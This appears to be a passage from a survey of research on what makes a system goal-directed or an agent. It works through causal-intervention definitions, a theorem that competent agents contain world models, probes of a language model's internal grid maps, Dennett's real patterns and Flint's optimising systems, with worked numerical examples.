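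That is a good reason not to worry about such tables in practice, but complete copies are possible in small worlds. Noughts and crosses has eight winning lines, so there are 256 variants of the game, one for each choice of which lines count. The board has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, so a table covering every variant needs at most about five million entries. It would match a searching program in every variant. Shimi would call the two programs equally goal-directed, but someone who thinks having a goal requires a certain kind of thinking would not.

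The two sides disagree less about method. The full AlphaGo system searches through possible continuations, while one of its networks can play well without any search. It would be hard to tell them apart by watching their moves, but knowing which one is playing helps predict its moves in new positions. Shimi can accept this use of internal structure because it serves to predict further behaviour. The two sides still disagree about how much an observer can learn from behaviour without assumptions about how the system thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that inferring a goal requires such assumptions.

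### Agents as systems that would adapt

Complete behaviour includes what a system would do if the world worked differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

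Their main example is another mouse, which starts on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse can't see it. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Other values of p and q can change which choice is better:

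| Cheese on the right (q) | Step goes as intended (p) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

An ordinary causal diagram of this situation has arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to its utility. Kenton and colleagues give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the position is p, the mechanism of the utility is q, and the mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

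An experimenter can find dependencies between mechanisms by changing one and checking whether another responds. If lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the mouse's rule from "go right" to "go left", the diagram gets an arrow from q to the decision rule. Lowering p to 0.25 would reveal an arrow from p to the rule. The equivalent experiment on the rock reveals no such arrow.

The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese for only one run, after the mouse has formed a habit of going right, it will still go right, and this isn't evidence against its being an agent. The change therefore has to last for many runs, and the experimenter has to wait until the mouse has stopped learning before recording its new rule.

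Kenton and colleagues give one algorithm that builds the diagram from such experiments, and another that uses it to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. The observer therefore doesn't have to identify the agent or its objectives in advance. In maximum entropy goal-directedness, by contrast, the observer starts by choosing the decision variables.

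Whether a thermostat counts as an agent under this definition depends on whether the process that created it is included. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't because it no longer changes.

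Under the definition, a lookup table that lists one action for each position isn't an agent on its own, because it doesn't adapt. But a table that copies a learning planner after every possible history passes the same test, because it would switch whenever the planner would. The definition is therefore about behaviour, as Shimi wanted, including behaviour in circumstances that may never occur.

Kenton and colleagues think this improves on Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices in two ways. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour already has such a short description that attributing a goal to the system can't shorten it further. Orseau and colleagues' method also uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it might classify the rock as an agent. This second criticism is weaker than the first, because "stay put" is a very short mechanical rule and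 the method would probably classify the rock as a device.

The causal test requires that the experimenter can measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms, and that the ordinary variables don't cause one another in a loop. A negative result may also just reflect which changes the experimenter tried. In the last row of the table, for example, the cheese has become much less likely to be on the right, but going right is still better, so a perfectly rational mouse wouldn't change its rule.

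The definition gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so it can be used to identify agents but not to rank them by how strongly they pursue a goal. A mouse that changes from always going right to going right 99% of the time gets the same verdict as one that switches sides completely, because both have an arrow into their decision rule. Everitt, a co-author, commented on a forum post by zac_kenton that the work's main value is in clarifying concepts. He considered it almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms for inferring causes exist.

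### What an agent must know to achieve many goals

An experimenter can also leave the world as it is and change the goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that does well enough at many goals must have learned a model of its environment. They infer this model from the agent's policy and its goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model of the environment.

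Their agent receives a goal as an instruction and chooses actions to achieve it. A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of such sub-goals, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives, in which case its depth is that of the longest alternative. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

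Two numbers describe the agent, a failure rate δ and a maximum depth n. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest P(success) of any policy.

If the best policy repairs the machine or finds an engineer with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed with probability at least 0.72. The failure rate δ is therefore a form of regret, expressed as a share of ideal performance. Because the best policy is chosen from all policies, the definition counts failures caused by limited ability, unlike Everitt and colleagues' capability-relative score.

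The theorem assumes a Markov decision process with finitely many states, all reachable from one another. The agent sees the state, acts deterministically and has at least two actions. The *world model* to be recovered is the set of *transition probabilities*, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

### Reading probabilities from a choice between goals

The proof makes the agent bet on what will happen. Suppose a robot version of the mouse on ice accepts any instruction. It is told to step right from the middle square ten times, returning to the middle after each attempt, and it may win in either of two ways:

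- It opens with a step to the left, and then more than 7 of the ten attempts succeed.
- It opens with a step to the right, and then at most 7 of them succeed.

The robot's opening step shows which outcome it is betting on and doesn't count as an attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.75, the first bet wins with probability 0.53 and the second with 0.47, so an optimal robot opens to the left. When the experimenter raises the threshold to 8, the probability of more than 8 successes is 0.24, so the robot opens to the right. The algorithm subtracts one half from the threshold at which the robot switches and divides by the number of attempts, which gives (8 − 0.5)/10 = 0.75.

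This estimate happens to be exact. If the true probability were 0.7, the robot would switch at 7 and the estimate would be 0.65. More attempts allow finer estimates. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole world model, and the experimenter only needs to see the agent's choices.

A less competent robot may switch at the wrong threshold, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. With a failure rate of 0.2, it must win with probability at least 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.42 when the threshold is 7. It may therefore bet on "at most 7", which would give an estimate of 0.65. It can't bet on "at most 6" when the threshold is 6, because that bet wins with probability 0.22 and the robot needs at least 0.62.

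In general, if P is the true transition probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

This bound applies to a slightly simpler estimate that doesn't subtract the half. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, since each attempt involves two sub-goals and the opening step adds one. With P = 0.75 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 0.15. A thousand attempts reduce it to 0.015. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, a thousand attempts give a bound of 0.043, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on such long goals still reveals a fairly accurate model.

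The bound is less informative about rare events. For an optimal agent, a depth of 201 and an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the bound is also about 0.01, so the agent may be badly wrong about how rare the outcome is.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and agents that see only part of the state. For random agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent can choose between two opposite bets by tossing a coin. It then wins half the time overall, so its failure rate on the choice is never more than one half, even though its bets carry no information about the ice. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

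### Short-sighted agents and stored models

The theorem gives no useful information about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an optimal short-sighted agent's policy places no limits on the transition probabilities. A robot that has to be on a particular square after its next step needs to know only which action is most likely to take it there. If stepping right is the best action, the robot will do it whether it works 75% or 95% of the time. The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

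The theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, not that the agent consults its model or uses it to plan. A lookup table copied from a planner would produce the same bets and the same estimates. Anyone who thinks that planning is essential to having a goal therefore needs evidence beyond the theorem.

It is still a stronger result than the older *good regulator theorem*, which people often cite as proof that whatever controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the older theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller is deterministic. A controller that always does the same thing would then count as a model of its environment.

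The recovered model normally describes the real environment, since the agent has to do well there. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that does well only according to its own beliefs, which may be false. The same algorithm then recovers those beliefs. This is an alternative to explaining behaviour by arbitrary beliefs, because the agent has to act consistently on one model across many goals. But the observer must assume that such a model exists and know which goal the agent is pursuing each time.

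Adapting to a new environment requires more knowledge than pursuing a new goal in the same environment. Suppose two features of a room always change together. An agent can plan perfectly in that room without knowing which feature causes the other, but if someone changes one by hand, the agent may need to know. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them showing that an agent that adapts to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. Kenton and colleagues' definition also concerns adaptation, but it requires only that the policy change, whether or not the new policy is good.

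Richens and colleagues tested a simplified form of their algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. For goals built from up to 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The algorithm still worked well because the agents did well on average.

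These agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model from choices alone, but it doesn't test whether agents built without an explicit model acquire one. Increasing the limit from 50 to 600 repetitions barely improved the results. For the least experienced agents, the error was still 0.155, probably because their own models were wrong by about that much.

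### Looking inside a language model

Inferring a model from an agent's choices requires giving the agent many carefully designed goals. Researchers with access to a neural network can also examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. Besides testing how GPT-OSS-20B moves through grids, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers meant to predict particular facts from the activations.

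The first test was whether the model's behaviour depended on how a grid was laid out. The grids were reflected, rotated and transposed, and the start was swapped with the goal. These changes leave the task equally hard, and none made a significant difference in 300 paired comparisons. This supports the view that the model's moves depend on the task and not on an accidental preference, such as a tendency to go right.

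To decode a map, the researchers gave a probe the model's activations and the coordinates of a square, and trained it to classify the square as agent, goal, wall or open space. Using activations from just before the model started its written reasoning, the best probe classified around 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A simpler linear probe classified only 39.1% correctly on those grids. The decoded maps usually marked the agent and the goal in the right area, but they also marked neighbouring squares and often missed walls. Even on 15 × 15 grids, the best guesses for the agent's and goal's positions were on average less than two squares off.

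Arghal and colleagues then asked whether moves that looked like mistakes made sense on the decoded map. An agent that misjudges where the goal is may take a wrong turn while still trying to reach it. On average across grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, and 57.9% of its wrong moves in the real grid were right on the map. The results depended strongly on how densely walls filled the grid:

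| Wall density | Moves optimal in the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 (a maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate internal maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures. The evidence is weakest in mazes, where the model made the most mistakes and the map accounted for little more than a third of them. The percentages are also hard to judge without knowing how often a random wrong move would fit the map, because two of the four directions in an open grid often lead towards the goal.

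In the reverse comparison, moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid at least 60% of the time at every grid size and wall density. The model must therefore have used information that the map lacked, perhaps about walls. Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single best guess for each position discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed for several likely positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But if a move counts whenever it suits any of several positions, adding positions will raise the share of moves accounted for even if the map is no better.

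The decoded map also became less accurate during the model's reasoning, falling from about 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode. A probe for planned moves identified the next move 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning than afterwards, but the probe got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would achieve 0.1%, but a probe could beat that without detecting a plan, because paths through a grid often continue in the same direction. These results suggest that the model had some information about later moves before it started reasoning, but they are weak evidence of a detailed plan.

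The internal evidence doesn't explain the model's detours to useless keys. These detours were the clearest sign in the behavioural tests that something other than the stated goal influenced the model. The map probes had no category for keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, but they didn't look for this association in the model's internals.

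A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so the researchers also intervened on the activations. They paired 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, and copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only at the words describing the grid or at the last position before the answer. A change is almost guaranteed at that last position, because the model computes its answer from those activations.

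Arghal and colleagues think the information may be spread across many layers. This would explain why probes can find it in one layer even though changing that layer has no effect. Their experiments don't rule out that the decoded map is a by-product with no role in choosing moves.

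## Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

The probes that Arghal and colleagues used to decode a language model's map had no category for keys, so they couldn't have found a key even if the model had represented one. Other methods also depend on the observer's choices. Orseau and colleagues' probability that a system is an agent depends on which goals and devices the observer lists, and MacDermott and colleagues' score depends on which target variables the observer picks. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no method can avoid such choices. In their view, a system is or isn't an agent only relative to a *frame*, the set of choices the observer has made.

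### The choices behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues require an agent to have four properties, which they take largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. Each property requires a decision from the observer:

| Property | What the observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary separates the system from its surroundings | Where the boundary runs | A stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the world |
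| The system is the source of its actions | Which causal variables to consider | A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it |
| The system has a goal | What separates a meaningful goal from a trivial one | One can say that a rock wants to roll downhill |
| The system adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule can give different outputs for different inputs |

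"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" defines agency as having four properties, and infers that agency depends on the observer's frame because each property does. That follows only if the system has all four properties in one frame and lacks at least one in another. Suppose a system is the source of its actions only if the observer draws a wide boundary, and has a meaningful goal only if the boundary is narrow. Both properties then depend on the frame, but the system isn't an agent in any frame.

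This is easy to arrange if the observer can make the four choices independently, but these aren't fully independent, because the boundary affects what counts as coming from inside. Abel and colleagues also claim only that, in some cases, the source of action depends on the frame. Their argument therefore makes it plausible that the verdict varies for many systems, but not that it varies for all. An answer that requires a frame can also be the same in every frame. Speed is always relative to something, yet light in a vacuum has the same speed for all observers in uniform motion. Abel and colleagues call their arguments purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work.

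### One thermostat, three boundaries

Consider a room with an electric heater and a thermostat set to 20°C. The room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. An observer could draw the boundary in at least three places:

| Boundary around | What goes in | What comes out | A goal that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor | Heat from the air in the room | An electrical signal | Match the signal to the temperature |
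| The thermostat | Heat from the air in the room, the setting | A command to the heater | Keep the room near 20°C |
| The whole room | Electricity | Heat lost through the walls | Keep its own interior near 20°C |

Drawing the system's boundary around the room instead of the thermostat puts the heater inside the system and makes 20°C an internal condition, like an animal's body temperature. The system then also looks more adaptive, because it draws 1,000 watts when it is 10°C outside and 2,000 watts when it is freezing. The sensor alone hardly seems to be an agent, although its signal helps control the room's temperature. It would work the same way if someone connected it to a display instead of the heater, but it would no longer help control the temperature.

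Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that these are simply three different systems, and their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone. Even if everyone agrees to discuss the thermostat, one observer can call it adaptive because its command changes with the temperature, and another can deny this because its rule never changes.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency a property of the perspective rather than of the system. They propose a necessary condition based on how a system processes information. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule, and Class III systems change their own rule as a result of their past activity. Under this condition, only Class III systems can be agents.

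Whether a system meets this condition still depends on how an observer describes it. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats under Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off control. The border of Class III also depends on description, because an observer can describe a program that learns as changing its rule or as following one fixed rule that reads and updates a larger memory.

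### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by examining how researchers try to measure goals. They argue that a score for goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

Their main objection to behavioural measures is that it is hard to tell a goal from a more detailed version of it. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or only the protein in it. It may want to eat now or to secure the cheese for later.

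Measures based on a system's internals have two further problems. Different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may learn to find cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow.

To illustrate the first of these difficulties, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. When there were enough networks to give reliable results, the probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. This is a lot to infer from one failure. Sorting data points is a very minimal kind of goal, and a different probe might have succeeded, as they acknowledge.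 The probes were also given only raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues could roughly locate a model's goal square from its activations.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges when several agents interact in a realistic simulation. Researchers would watch for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first assigning each agent a goal. The proposal draws partly on mouse research, in which neuroscientists found brain activity that tracks progress through a task instead of representing a particular goal.

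Simulations would help with agents that respond to one another, which are hard to represent in a single causal diagram. But to record whether an agent persists in pursuing an outcome, the researcher must still choose which outcomes count as the same. Rajcic and Søgaard also admit that a simulation may differ from the real setting, and that people may use AI systems differently in future. They accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

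### Relative measures can be exact

A measure that depends on the observer's choices can still have a definite value once those choices are stated. Suppose a room is equally likely to be too cold or warm enough, and a thermostat's sensor gets this wrong one time in ten. The thermostat turns the heater on exactly when the sensor indicates cold. If the observer draws the boundary around the whole thermostat, the thermostat makes the right choice for the room 90% of the time, and its maximum entropy goal-directedness towards a comfortable room is 0.37 nats. If the observer leaves the sensor outside, the remaining switch always makes the best choice given the signal, and it scores 0.69 nats. Two observers who get these numbers don't disagree about any fact, because they have scored different decision-makers, and each can check the other's calculation.

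An observer can also partly test how specific a goal should be. Suppose that "wants cheddar" takes 5 more bits to describe than "wants cheese". An observer offers the mouse cheddar and Brie side by side ten times, and it takes the cheddar every time. "Wants cheese" gives each choice a probability of ½, for a total loss of 10 bits. "Wants cheddar" predicts every choice, so it is 5 bits better overall despite its longer description. After only three choices, it would have been 2 bits worse. If the mouse only ever encounters cheddar, only the preference for shorter descriptions favours "wants cheese".

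Dennett had already rejected the idea that whether something has beliefs is only a matter of the observer's interpretation. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well the stance predicts behaviour is "perfectly objective". He imagined Martians who could predict everything on Earth from physics alone. They could calculate each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares, but they would miss a real pattern if they didn't also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

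Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) made this idea more precise. A pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item. His example is a picture of 900 black or white dots that form vertical bars, with some dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Suppose the rule for the bars takes 50 bits. If a quarter of the dots are flipped, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 730 bits, so the whole description takes about 780 and the pattern is real. If half the dots are flipped, the exceptions alone take about 900 bits, so the rule no longer shortens the description and there is no real pattern.

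Two observers can also find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's story, Jones and Brown both make money betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern with many exceptions, while Brown uses a complicated pattern with few. Suppose Jones uses the 50-bit rule and is wrong a quarter of the time, while Brown has a 500-bit rule and is wrong 5% of the time. For 900 dots, Brown's description takes about 760 bits and Jones's about 780. For 9,000 dots, Brown's takes about 3,100 bits and Jones's about 7,350. Brown's rule then compresses the data much better, but Jones may still prefer his own because it is quicker to use.

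Some frames make prediction far easier than others. Dennett describes a chess-playing computer built entirely from cells in the Game of Life. Someone who recognises the computer can predict its next move by looking for a good one, while someone who doesn't must calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Both can choose their frame, but not how well it works. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as a possible principle for choosing between frames.

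This principle doesn't always single out one interpretation. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may predict equally well, in which case there may be no further fact about which is right. The problem is greatest for simple systems. The same thermostat mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it is specific to heat. If engineers add a camera that detects shivering people, a program that buys fuel from the cheapest dealer and a routine that checks the windows for draughts, the system fits very few other jobs, and it becomes hard to interpret it as doing anything but heating a room. Kosoy similarly conjectures that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals.

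*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the condition that a goal should unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no single chemical mechanism covers all these cases and nothing else. Its desire for food therefore unifies facts that a mechanical account leaves separate. A single mechanism explains everything a basic thermostat does, so by this condition attributing a goal to it adds little.

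### Optimising systems

Some theorists try to avoid drawing a boundary between agent and environment. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint considers a whole physical system, including both whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on. The system is an *optimising system* if it tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, the *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even after disturbances.

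Under Flint's definition, a heated room counts as an optimising system. On a cold day it ends up near 20°C whether it starts at 10°C or 30°C, and it recovers after someone opens a window for a while. A tree also qualifies, although it has no separate part that does the optimising, because it grows towards its full size and may sprout again after someone cuts it down. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one during play changes where they all come to rest and nothing brings them back. Yudkowsky's optimisation power depends on how improbable the result is, whereas Flint's definition depends mainly on whether the system recovers.

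Flint describes optimising systems along three dimensions. *Robustness* is the range of disturbances a system can absorb. *Duality* is how clearly one can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Turning the thermostat's dial changes the room's target temperature, but no tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different place. Adding a robot that pushes the ball over obstacles makes the system more robust to obstacles but more fragile in another way, since one altered bit in the robot's memory might disable it.

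Flint gives the example of a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2). An estimate of 1 becomes 1.004, and further steps bring it to 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 halfway through, the next step reduces it to 2.916, and the program still reaches the right answer. Flint counts every number the computer can store as part of the basin, but this is too broad. The program ends at −1.414 if it starts from −1, and if it starts from 30, it jumps to about −78 and then to numbers of ever larger magnitude.

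The definition needs no boundary inside the system, but the observer must still choose the system's outer limits, its possible configurations, the target set, the disturbances that matter and a time period. A satellite in low orbit isn't an optimising system if the target is its current orbit, because it doesn't return there after a push. It may be one if the target is "wreckage on the ground", because atmospheric drag brings it down from many orbits. The choice of configurations also affects any measure of strength that compares the sizes of the basin and the target. A program that keeps resetting a variable to zero reaches one of 256 possible values if the variable has 8 bits, and one of about 18 billion billion if it has 64.

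Flint's concept of an optimising system also covers things that aren't agents, such as a ball rolling into a valley. Flint treats goal-directed agents as a narrower group.

### Agents as patterns in a larger process

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tries to find an agent's boundary in the dynamics of the world. He models the world as a *multivariate Markov chain*, a collection of variables whose current values determine the probabilities of their next values. The Game of Life is an example without randomness. A glider in this game consists of five live cells, but it can't be defined as a fixed set of cells because it occupies different ones as it moves. Biehl therefore looks for patterns that extend across both space and time, each made up of specific values of specific variables at specific times.

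Such a pattern counts as an *entity* if each part makes the others more probable. For any way of dividing the pattern into parts, one calculates

log₂ [P(whole pattern) / product of the probabilities of its parts],

and takes the lowest value over all divisions. The pattern is an entity if this value is positive.

Suppose two independent cells, A and B, each start on or off with probability ½ and never change. The pattern "A is on at times 1 and 2" has probability ½, and so does each of its two parts. Dividing the pattern's probability by the product of its parts' probabilities and taking the logarithm gives log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit, so the pattern is an entity. The pattern "A and B are both on at times 1 and 2" has probability ¼. Dividing it into four single values gives 2 bits, but dividing it into A's history and B's history gives log₂(¼ / ¼) = 0. The lowest value for any division is 0, so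 the two histories don't form one entity.

Treating time and space together avoids a problem with methods that identify objects separately at each moment. When two gliders collide and one emerges, such methods don't show which of the two, if either, has survived. Biehl's measure evaluates whole histories, but this requires a lot of computation. A glider has 20 live cells over four time steps, and there are about 52 trillion ways to divide these cells alone into groups.

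Biehl still has to specify the variables, the rules and the starting probabilities. The measure also doesn't always select one pattern. "A is on at times 1, 2 and 3" scores 1 bit, the same as the shorter pattern inside it, so someone has to decide which is the object of interest. Some entities aren't agents. A soap bubble, for example, is an entity because its parts make one another more probable, but it isn't an agent. Biehl then defines what it means for an entity to act and perceive, but the thesis doesn't cover the pursuit of goals.

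One way to fill this gap is to derive the goal from what keeps the entity in existence. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) defines goal-directedness in living things as maintenance biased towards staying viable, and reserves "agency" for systems that also anticipate changes and adjust how they interact with their surroundings. An observer must still state the scale of description, because the parts of an organism decay and regrow at different rates. By this definition, an ordinary thermostat and most chess programs have no goals, because they do nothing to keep themselves in working order. Counting winning as a chess program's goal therefore requires a different criterion.
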